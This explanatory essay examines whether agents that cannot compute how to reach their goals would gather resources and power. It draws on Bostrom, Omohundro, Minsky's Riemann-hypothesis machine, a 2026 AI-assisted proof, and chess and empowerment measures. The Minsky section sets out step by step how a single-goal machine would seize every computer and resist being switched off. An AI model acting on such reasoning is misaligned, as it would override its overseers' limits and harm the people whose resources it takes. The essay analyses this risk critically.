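# Acquiring resources and power when a goal cannot be computed

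## What an agent can do when it cannot work out how to reach its goal

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a company or a computer program that plans. Textbook models usually assume that the agent has unlimited power to calculate, so it can work out where every available course of action leads and take the best one. Real agents can rarely do this. Parents may want their child to be thriving at forty, but they have no way to compute which school at age six would bring that about.

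According to one argument, an agent that cannot work out how to reach its goal will gather resources that are useful for many ends, such as money, energy, materials and computing. It will also avoid closing off choices. It can plan for these things even when it cannot plan for the goal itself. The argument grew out of debates about advanced AI, where several writers had claimed that machines with very different purposes would all seek resources and power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes). Those writers mostly had in mind machines that plan extremely well. Whether the conclusion also holds for an agent that plans badly, or whose goal cannot be planned for at all, depends a good deal on the goal.

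### Goals, means and computation

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any final goal could go with more or less any level of intelligence, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A very intelligent machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

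The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. Bostrom allows that an unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. The version Armstrong defends excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one whose description would take up five planets' worth of material, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time.

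Those last exclusions concern the difficulty of holding a goal, but a goal that is easy to state can still be hopeless to pursue. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about the theory of AI alignment, includes the difficulty of reaching a goal in the thesis itself: "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." In the weak form, if a goal is tractable, at least one possible agent design pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent faces no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal.

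Arbital explains the idea with a bribe. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble earning the money. They would estimate how many paperclips each policy (a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation) would yield, and they would look for policies with high estimates. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems and could solve them equally well, though some critics suspect that certain final goals would slow an agent down. The condition covers only this search for actions. If an agent had special trouble *continuing* to want paperclips, that would be evidence against the thesis.

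If no payment, however large, would help anyone work out how to do something, wanting it for its own sake will not help an agent either. A goal is intractable for a given agent when the agent cannot, with the computing it has, find actions that achieve it well. An agent can have an intractable goal even if it is brilliant at everything else.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that acquiring resources is one of them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, which was based on that paper, named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that even this robot could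 use more computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would prefer to get these resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate aims, including survival, better thinking and acquiring resources, would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

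Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a half-formal version of the claim that leaves out intractable goals. It starts with every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language and treats each one as a utility function, that is, a numerical score for outcomes. It then discards the programs that nobody could run in a realistic time, and those for which a realistic amount of computing could not find high-scoring policies. The test is whether at least 90 per cent of the remaining programs would favour a strategy of the kind in question. Because intractable goals are removed before the count, accepting convergence in this form gives no reason to expect it of an agent with such a goal, and a separate argument is needed.

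### The argument for gathering resources first

The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives a biological version of the argument. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants. But a long-lived animal reproduces about 10^11 neural clock cycles after birth, and a brain running on 20 watts cannot simulate that far ahead. The animal can instead pursue power in a broad sense, including health, knowledge, status and room for manoeuvre. The essay draws on work by Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2005 looked for a quantity that an organism could raise with only local knowledge and prompt feedback. A bacterium with more sugar can survive to reach more places, and a chimpanzee with higher rank has more choice of mates.

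Biology is an imperfect model for the present question. Selection built animals with an appetite for status; no chimpanzee ever worked out that status would serve its genes. An agent that knows its final goal has to do the reasoning for itself, and the reasoning would run like this:

1. The agent has a final goal and cannot compute a good policy for it.
2. The agent can compute policies that bring in resources or keep options open, since these lie nearer and take less foresight.
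3. The agent can later turn resources and options into progress on the final goal, either by spending them on it directly or by buying the computing with which to find a better policy.
4. So acquiring resources and keeping options open is the best use of the agent's limited thinking now.

This argument differs from the older one because it includes buying computing power, which an agent can use to look for the best policy if it doesn't already know it. Bostrom touches on this in describing a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space. It would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, partly to build computers that calculate better ways of using that region. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) suggest that limited agents may have their own convergent incentives to acquire computing power and "information about difficult-to-compute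 logical truths". They offer this as a direction for research, and their theorems do not cover it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that resources would help to the conclusion that getting them is the best thing to do. In Arbital's example, paying someone $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco gets the buyer there, but so does a $400 ticket from someone else. An agent stuck on its goal could instead keep thinking about the problem with the machines it already has, try something small and see what happens, or find somebody who has solved a similar problem and copy them. According to Arbital, a strategy as broad as "acquire resources" is unlikely to do worse than its opposite, whereas a narrow one such as mining with pickaxes easily might. That seems right for an agent with a long future and few obstacles, but it is much less clear for an agent that has only an afternoon.

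### Three kinds of ignorance

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three situations in which somebody does not know something about a goal.

**An observer does not know what the agent wants.** Bostrom introduces instrumental convergence in this setting, as a way to predict something about a machine whose final goals are unknown. In an example from Arbital, a traveller lands on a distant planet and finds huge metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller can infer that somebody built them for a purpose without knowing what it was, because so many purposes require moving matter and energy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models the observer's uncertainty by randomly drawing the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The probabilities stay the same however the scores are shuffled among the outcomes. The randomness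 represents only the observer's uncertainty. The agent knows its own utility function and follows whichever strategy has the highest expected utility, meaning the average score weighted by probability.

An agent may not know its own goal. Bostrom remarks that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Such an agent has a reason to keep its options open until it finds out what its goal is, although those options may be worth little to it if it never does.

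The agent's goal is clear, but the agent cannot compute how to reach it.

Results about one of these situations do not necessarily apply to another. Suppose someone proved that most utility functions would lead a perfect planner to stockpile energy. An observer could use that result to predict that a planner would probably stockpile, but the planner could not use it to decide what to do, because it has one particular goal and not one drawn at random. Arbital gives the example of someone who treasures a certain oak tree. That person has no reason to cut it down merely because most of the goals they might have had would favour using it for timber.

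Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a perfect planner, an agent that always takes the best available strategy. They acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their model is not suited to working out when a limited agent would start to gather resources. They still expect that a sufficiently powerful approximate planner would strip a region of resources if it could figure out how, but whether it could figure that out remains an open question.

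An agent that cannot compute how to reach its goal is in some ways like one that does not know its goal. If it cannot work out where a position leads, it could treat the position's value as unknown, as an undecided person does with a career, and keep several positions available until it can calculate further. But this makes sense only if it will eventually complete the calculation, and for some goals it never will.

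### Goals that more computing cannot touch

Arbital's example of such a goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. A hash function turns a digital input of any length into a short string of bits of fixed length. SHA-512, a standard hash function in computer security, produces 512 bits, and its designers meant the output to look random. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the output bits, and there is no known way to tell which ones without running the function. Nobody would know how to start on this goal, however much they were paid.

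To steer towards a hash of zero, the agent would have to predict the exact state of the entire universe, including itself and its computers, after each action it might take. One wrong bit would make the predicted hash wrong. Even with perfect predictions, it would be looking for roughly one state in 2^512, or about one in 10^154. The agent therefore estimates the chance of a zero at any given moment as 2^-512, whichever action it considers. If the universe passes through N moments that count, and the agent cannot change N, its expected score is N/2^512 whatever it does. That score is the same with a galaxy full of computers as with none, so resources have no value to the agent.

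Some actions would lead to more zeros than others, but the agent cannot tell which. An agent that could compute everything would see the differences and would want as many actions as possible to choose from. Those extra options are worthless to the limited agent, even though it has the same goal, so results about agents with unlimited computation do not necessarily apply to limited ones.

An indifferent agent may still take resources, though. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide their model universe into regions and look at one whose state the agent does not care about. If the agent can draw resources from that region without lasting harm to its other plans, then at least one of its best strategies does so. If the extra resources also let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then *all* of its best strategies do so. The agent with the universe-hash goal can meet the first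 condition but never the second. It may hoard energy, sit still or build sandcastles, and even an observer who knew its goal perfectly would have no grounds for predicting which.

The indifference is also fragile, because it depends on the agent being certain that nothing it does changes its chance of success. A real agent might assign a tiny probability to SHA-512 having a flaw, or to physics being far simpler than it looks, and more computing power would help it check. It would then slightly prefer to have more resources.

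Arbital's example of a self-contradictory goal is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A one-line proof shows that no arrangement of apples qualifies, so every policy scores nothing in every possible world. The universe's hash, by contrast, could come out as zero by luck, and a better policy exists even if no one will ever find it. Armstrong points out that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as constructing a disproof of *modus ponens* (the rule that takes "if A then B" together with A and yields B) within classical logic. That agent would soon see that its task amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. If it has any doubt that classical logic is consistent, it has something to investigate and a use for computers. The agent with the apple goal would have a similar reason to investigate only if it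 had doubts about odd and even numbers.

### A search that more machines can speed up

In a slightly different version of the hash goal, the agent wants to find any input whose SHA-512 hash begins with k zero bits. Each new input has a 2^-k chance of succeeding. No shortcut is known, so the agent can only keep trying inputs, which takes about 2^k tries on average.

For k = 80 that is roughly 1.2 × 10^24 tries. A single computer making ten million tries a second would need nearly four billion years. At 10^18 tries a second, the search takes about 14 days, and with ten times as many machines again, about a day and a half. Whether the goal is intractable therefore depends on how much computing power the agent has. The argument for acquiring resources is strongest in this case, because the agent doesn't know which input will work and a cleverer method seems unlikely to find it, but the agent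 knows exactly how much each additional machine would speed up the search.

For k = 256, the search is hopeless with or without more machines. At 10^18 tries a second, it would take about 3.7 × 10^51 years, and ten times as many machines would cut this to 3.7 × 10^50. They would raise the chance of success in a year of searching from about 2.7 × 10^-52 to 2.7 × 10^-51.

That is still an improvement, and an agent with no other goal and nothing to lose would prefer the larger set. Bostrom describes the same behaviour in an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether there really are 32 and whether each meets the specification, and keep acquiring resources for more tests. It would gain less each time, but would continue as long as no other action offered more.

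But almost any other goal would outweigh the gain from the extra machines. Suppose the hash-searching agent also has a faint liking for paperclips, and values one paperclip at a trillionth (10^-12) of what it would give to find the hash. On the same scale, a year's use of the extra machines is worth about 2.5 × 10^-51, so the agent would scrap all of them for a single paperclip. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result: an agent that cares about the state of a region is still guaranteed to tap it for resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. With k = 256, the gain is so small that the guarantee fails to apply if the agent has nearly any competing concern. Most agents one can think of, including people, have more than one goal. If one of their goals were intractable in this way, whether they gathered resources would depend on the others.

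### Conditions on the argument

Resources, then, must raise the score that the agent can actually achieve. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to want every last joule of energy: for each plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A limited agent must also be able to find the better plan, or at least expect to find it once it has the extra joule. The search for 80 zero bits meets this requirement, but the hash of the universe does not.

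The agent must also have time to use what it gathers. Suppose it runs 10^18 tries a second on the 80-bit problem and could have ten times the machines if it stopped searching to get them. Past failures do not bring success any closer, so the agent can expect to search for another 14 days with its current machines, or 1.4 days with the larger set once it has them. Getting more machines therefore shortens the expected total time if it takes less than about 12.6 days. A deadline can change this. In a single full day of searching, the original machines have about a 7 per cent chance of success and the larger set about 51 per cent, but if the agent has only that day, machines that arrive on the second day are useless. Bostrom attaches similar limits to the convergence thesis. Agents without cheap technology for acquiring resources may find that doing so is not worth the investment, and a latecomer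 may find that rivals have already taken whatever was within reach.

Finally, the agent must be able to plan the acquisition itself. At a minimum, according to Arbital, it has to understand that it is a program that achieves more when it runs on more computing, unless past rewards have trained it to acquire resources without that understanding. It also has to find a route to the resources, and a route it cannot compute is no help. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the example of fairly short character strings that anyone could type into a computer today to take control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. No one can work out what the strings are, so a measure of options that counts every physically possible action and ignores computation would wrongly treat that money as available to everyone.

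Even when an agent can plan how to gain resources and power, it may be unsure which option to choose. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that holds across final goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face, though such measures become more informative when near-absolute power is within reach. One position might bring more money and another more knowledge, and which is better for the agent can depend on its final goal. A perfect planner would use its goal to decide, but an agent that cannot calculate with its goal has to choose on some other basis.

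## Proving the Riemann hypothesis: Minsky's thought experiment and the proof of 2026

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. This is the best-known story about a machine that gathers resources because it cannot yet reach its goal. The earliest printed version that is easy to trace is one sentence in the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They wrote that Minsky "once suggested" the idea, but gave no date or occasion.

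Bostrom told a larger-scale version, with the same reasoning, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Williams (2026) retells it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, someone asks an AI agent to prove the hypothesis, and the agent turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible.

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on the gap between the actual number of primes below a given size and the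 number mathematicians would expect.

The Riemann hypothesis suits Minsky's thought experiment because a computer can recognise success by checking a fully written-out proof line by line. Someone who wants the hash of the universe to be zero, by contrast, has no way to begin. A computer could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually find a proof of the hypothesis if one existed. For most of the problem's history, nobody could say how long that might take.

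### Why the machine does not stop

The story leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The machine's only goal is to prove the hypothesis, and it cannot do so with the computers it has.
2. It does not know how much computing a proof would take.
3. Having more computers never lowers its chance of success, because it can leave the extra ones idle.
4. As long as it thinks a proof might lie just beyond its present computers, more of them will raise its chance.
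5. Its goal sets no limit on cost and gives no value to anything else.
6. So it takes every computer there is, and then everything it can make into a computer.

Step 2 separates this case from the search for a hash beginning with 80 zero bits. Minsky's machine can't estimate how many machines would be enough, whereas an agent searching for the hash can roughly estimate this because it knows the odds of each try. With machines that make 10^19 tries a second, that agent can calculate that it has less than one chance in a billion of still searching after 30 days.

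Suppose the machine believes that the chance of a proof needing more than C units of computing is 1/C, for any C of at least 1. Then each time it doubles the total work it has done, it has an even chance of finding a proof. After 100 units without a proof, it has an even chance of needing more than another 100, and after a million, more than another million. Failure is evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, so the machine seeks more computers the longer it fails. In the hash search, by contrast, failure leaves the expected remaining work unchanged. The numbers depend on the machine's beliefs, but any belief that spreads the difficulty over many orders of magnitude leads to much the same behavior.

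The machine must also allow for the possibility that no proof exists. The hypothesis might have been false, or true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms. If it were false, a machine told to *settle* the question could finish by finding a counterexample, but a machine told to *prove* the hypothesis could never finish. Suppose the machine initially gives a 1 per cent chance that no proof exists, and otherwise keeps its earlier probabilities. After 100 units of failure, doubling its total work has only about a 25 per cent chance of producing a proof. After 10,000 units, that chance is about half a per cent, and the machine puts the probability that no proof exists at 99 per cent.

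A machine that also had a disease to cure would have switched its computers to that long before. The machine in the story has no other use for its computers, so a half per cent chance, or any chance above zero, is reason enough to continue.

The steps therefore depend on different features of the goal. Steps 1, 2 and 4 require the goal to be intractable, or at least appear so to the machine, because otherwise the machine would have little use for more computers. Steps 5 and 6 require the goal to have no limit and no other goals competing with it. An order to work on the hypothesis for a year with a fixed set of computers, and to acquire no others, would be just as hard to carry out, but it would give the machine no reason to use the rest of the planet. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible has a tractable goal, but it would still have reason to acquire all the matter it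 can.

Intractability does matter, though, because a machine that cannot tell how much effort a proof needs has no natural stopping point until it finds one. Its goal is one-off, but it may be no safer than a machine that wants endless paperclips. Even after finding a proof, it might keep collecting computers to make sure that the proof is correct, like Bostrom's agent that goes on counting its 32 paperclips.

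Step 3 is questionable because acquiring more computers can hurt, even though having them cannot. Acquiring them takes time that the machine could have spent on mathematics, and a machine that begins dismantling power stations gives people a strong reason to switch it off. The story assumes that the machine is free to act and powerful enough to win any struggle that follows.

### The proof of November 2026

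In 2026 AI systems began to work on the real problem. Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of its Claude language model to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed to prove it but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann said they should, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

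According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate copies of itself. The people in charge did little more than encourage it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis itself. Even showing that 100 per cent of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line would not have been a proof, since a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage.

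On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, without a conventional paper. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

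The checking took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified on 21 November that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the library's own, carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the result. Two of them are mathematically guaranteed, assuming set theory, to reject any false proof.

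Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately checked the proof. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

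Some doubt about the proof always remains, if only because the guarantee for the checkers assumes that set theory is sound. A machine with no other goal might have built a seventh checker, and then an eighth. The mathematicians stopped checking, or at least turned to more useful work. Rubinstein had already begun a long guide meant to let human readers understand the argument.

### Who guided the search, and with what computers

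Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a division of labour that shifted during the work. Alpöge had set the two of them to combine two quite different ideas that already appeared in a much simpler "toy" setting, and then guided them to the right analogue for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. In Alpöge's main example, the argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. Claude suggested using √X links to control a weighted count of prime powers up to X.

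The announcement includes a timeline that runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude had been working together for months. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column about mathematics and AI, says the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Torres summarises an earlier instalment that drew the same contrast with a large batch of OpenAI results, most of which came from a single prompt.

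Much less is known about the computers. In *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the blogger Grey Enlightenment objected on the day of the announcement that Alpöge had glossed over the computing power, which the blogger considered central to how the proof was possible. Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources but had not disclosed how much the project used. There seems to be no later figure for the amount of computing, the number most relevant to Minsky's story, nor any statement of whose machines were used.

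### Setting the proof beside the story

The proof supports the claim that the difficulty was unknown. Earlier in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, Williams reports. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz, who collected these forecasts, notes that many forecasters do not update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still much too late. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave the proof a 0.05 per cent chance and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

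The news also changed estimates for other problems, including P versus NP, a central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Within a week, prediction markets raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction. If estimates can move tenfold in a week on news about a different problem, an agent that judges its own goal to be out of reach should not put much trust in its judgement.

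This is a reason to reject the simplest version of gathering resources first. An agent that believed the forecasts in July and set aside ten years to build computers before attempting any number theory would have missed a proof that was four months away. A better plan would have put some effort into the problem throughout, because trying is also how an agent finds out how hard its goal is. In our made-up example, the machine learns how hard the problem is only by working on it and failing.

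On the other hand, AI companies had built up large amounts of computing for many purposes before Alpöge and Claude found their route to the proof, and it would be surprising if none of it had helped. That fits the idea that general-purpose resources can later serve a goal nobody had a plan for. But people made those investments with products to sell and many other uses in mind, so they are weak evidence of what a machine would do if its only goal were a proof.

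It is also unclear whether a lack of computing was the obstacle. Claude failed with 60 subordinate copies and little guidance, and a later effort succeeded with an expert's strategy. But the later effort could also build on OpenAI's result of 6 October, and it may have used a different model and a different amount of computing, so comparing the two attempts does not isolate the effect of any one factor. Torres relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A machine searching for such a proof would benefit from a library, and probably from living mathematicians, and it would lose both if it turned the planet into computers.

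As a rough estimate, suppose that each line of the 76,000-line proof involved only one yes-or-no choice. That would give 2^76,000 candidates, or about 10^22,900. If every one of the solar system's roughly 10^57 atoms tested 10^18 candidates a second for ten billion years, they would get through about 3 × 10^92. Unless a vastly shorter proof exists, a blind search is hopeless even with the whole solar system. Bostrom's machine needs a method that keeps producing better ideas as it expands onto more computers. Language models may well provide such a method up to a point, but one successful project of undisclosed size is not enough to establish how far the improvement continues.

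The largest difference between the story and the event is in step 5. Alpöge's project belonged to a company with other aims, and people chose the problem and steered the work. Torres reports that even the timing of the announcement was subject to a constraint Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The story is about a machine whose only goal is the proof, which has no budget and is free to take any resources. A project without those features could end peacefully whether or not Minsky was right about such a machine.

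Some reactions to the proof were instead about how capable AI has become. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and argued that the methods should generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. Williams thinks that is possible, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, step 6 would be easier for a future machine to carry out. Whether anyone will build a machine that satisfies step 5 depends on the goals and limits people give it, and on whether it keeps to them when a task is harder than expected.

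## Game programs that cannot search to the end

The goal of chess is easy to state, but no computer can reach it by pure calculation. Unlike a famous open problem, chess gives a definite result at the end of every game, and people have recorded many games, so it is a good place to measure how an agent does when it pursues stand-ins for its goal. The two oldest stand-ins in computer chess are material, the pieces a player has left, and mobility, the number of legal moves a player can make. A program pursues them because it cannot plan all the way to checkmate, and in doing so it gathers resources (material) and keeps its options open (which mobility roughly measures).

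### Shannon's formula

If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A program could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated how long that would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side can go about 10^120 ways. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one of these every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10^43 entries.

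Some games have a shortcut. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation in binary tells the player to move whether the position is won. Nobody knows a test like that for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximate score:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is 1 when White has one more queen. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. M is the number of legal moves, and its weight of 0.1 makes ten extra moves worth one pawn. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and gave the formula only as an illustration.

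The program then combines the score with a short search. It tries each of its moves and each possible reply, scores the resulting positions, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. It plays the move whose worst case is best. To look three moves ahead for each side, the program must score about 10^9 positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. People are far more selective. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud over a position, the master considered only 44 positions.

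### A worked position

Suppose White has a king on f5 and pawns on e4 and a2, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) The two e-pawns block each other. Each king guards its own e-pawn and attacks the other.

White's king has five legal moves and the a-pawn has two, which makes seven. Black's king has five and Black's pawn has none. White is a pawn ahead but has two isolated pawns to Black's one, so the score is

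1 − 0.5 × (2 − 1) + 0.1 × (7 − 5) = 0.7.

The score favours White, and White is in fact winning. If it is White's turn, White can push the a-pawn. Black must then move the king, and all five king moves leave the pawn on e5 unguarded. White then takes that pawn and can escort the remaining e-pawn to the far side of the board, where it becomes a queen.

Without the a-pawn, material is equal, each side has five moves and one isolated pawn, and the formula gives exactly zero, the score for an even game. But whoever has to move must abandon a pawn, and loses. Chess players call this *Zugzwang*, from the German for "compulsion to move". The formula gives zero whichever side is to move, although White loses if it is White's turn and wins if it is Black's.

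Shannon did not intend the formula for positions like this one. He mentioned *Zugzwang* as a feature of the endgame, and he thought the endgame needed a different program. A short search also corrects the mistake here, because the pawn is lost on the next move.

Counting options fails in *Zugzwang* because it ignores what each option is worth. The player has five moves, all of them bad, but another option would still help, since being allowed to pass would save the player. Shannon proved that if chess allowed passing, White could always get at least a draw. White would play a winning first move if one existed and otherwise pass, leaving Black in the mirror image of a position with no winning move.

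### Do material and mobility predict who wins?

The same year as Shannon's paper, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater (1950) checked both measures against masters' tournament games in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. On a scale from +1, where White always wins, to −1, where Black always does, being one pawn ahead at the 20th move was worth 0.27 to White and 0.21 to Black. But a player had won material by then in only 98 of 350 games, so a program guided by material alone would have had little basis for choosing moves during most of the opening and middle game.

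Mobility fills some of that gap. In 78 games that ended in a win by the 40th move, the winners had more legal moves on average, and their lead grew as the game went on. Slater then sorted games into wins, draws and losses from the position at move 20. Random sorting would give 89 error points per 100 games, a figure consistent with counting one point for confusing a win with a draw and two for confusing a win with a loss. Sorting by mobility reduced the total to 63 points, and using mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but estimated that the masters' later mistakes accounted for about 40 points, so no measure taken at move 20 could have come close to zero.

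These figures are correlations. A master with a good plan tends to end up with active pieces, so mobility may partly be a sign of good play rather than a cause of winning. Slater concluded only that a computer that maximised its lead in mobility, apart from immediate tactics, "might play a strategically tolerable" game. The lead matters because a player can gain as much by taking away the opponent's options as by adding to their own, and checkmate leaves the losing side with no legal moves.

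Sacrifices are a familiar case in which counting material fails. In a pattern called Philidor's Legacy, White moves the queen next to a cornered black king, where a white knight protects it. A black rook has to capture the queen, which fills the king's last escape square, and the knight gives checkmate. A program that stops calculating after the capture scores White as nine points worse off and rejects the queen move. If it looks one white move further, it finds the mate. Shannon expected his machine to give up a queen readily if the gain came within its calculating range. To reduce such errors, he suggested following forcing moves further and scoring a position only when no exchange was under way, but that can't help with a sacrifice whose benefit comes 20 moves later.

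Slater described such combinations as exchanging one kind of advantage for another, as when a player gives up a piece to open a line towards the enemy king. On this view, sacrifices are consistent with gathering resources, because the reason to have resources is to spend them. But an agent that can recognise resources and not the moment to spend them has a serious problem, because it will hoard them.

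### Empowerment

Material and mobility are specific to chess. Klyubin and colleagues' quantity from 2005, which they named empowerment, applies the idea of mobility to any agent whose actions affect what it later observes. The *n*-step empowerment of a state is the largest amount of information that *n* actions can carry about the state that results:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the sequence of *n* actions and S′ is the state afterwards. I(A; S′) is their mutual information in bits, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose a sequence.

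In a world without chance, the agent's actions determine the resulting state, so knowing them removes all uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is greatest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *n* steps, and one extra bit means twice as many reachable states. If the opponent's reply is ignored, a chess player with thirty legal moves that lead to thirty different positions has about 4.9 bits of one-step empowerment.

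Suppose an agent must try to step north, south, east or west each turn, and stays put if it hits a wall. After *n* steps, it can be in any of 2*n* + 1 cells if it starts in a long east–west corridor one cell wide, or any of (*n* + 1)² cells if it starts in the middle of a large open room.

| Steps | Action sequences | Corridor: cells (bits) | Open room: cells (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 (1.58) | 4 (2.00) |
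| 2 | 16 | 5 (2.32) | 9 (3.17) |
| 6 | 4,096 | 13 (3.70) | 49 (5.61) |
| 14 | 268,435,456 | 29 (4.86) | 225 (7.81) |

An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corridor for the room. It needs no goal to calculate empowerment, and it would make the same move whether it later wanted to find food, meet someone or hide.

Empowerment also differs from mobility when chance is involved. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014), in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, placed an agent on a wall between two identical rooms. It could drop into either room but could not climb back. It went east in 51.8 per cent of 1,000 runs and west in the rest. The researchers then gave the eastern room a 50 per cent chance on each run of scrambling the controls, so that "north", for example, moved the agent south. The agent chose west every time. An otherwise similar program that counted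 available moves still went east in about a quarter of its runs, because scrambling the controls makes the result of a move harder to predict but doesn't reduce the number of moves.

### Sokoban and Pac-Man without a goal

Anthony and colleagues then tested agents in two games, giving them the rules but no goal. For each possible sequence of *n* actions, an agent roughly forecasts the options that would remain over the next *m* steps. It groups sequences that lead to similar futures into "strategies" and keeps the sequence from each group that is expected to give it the most empowerment later.

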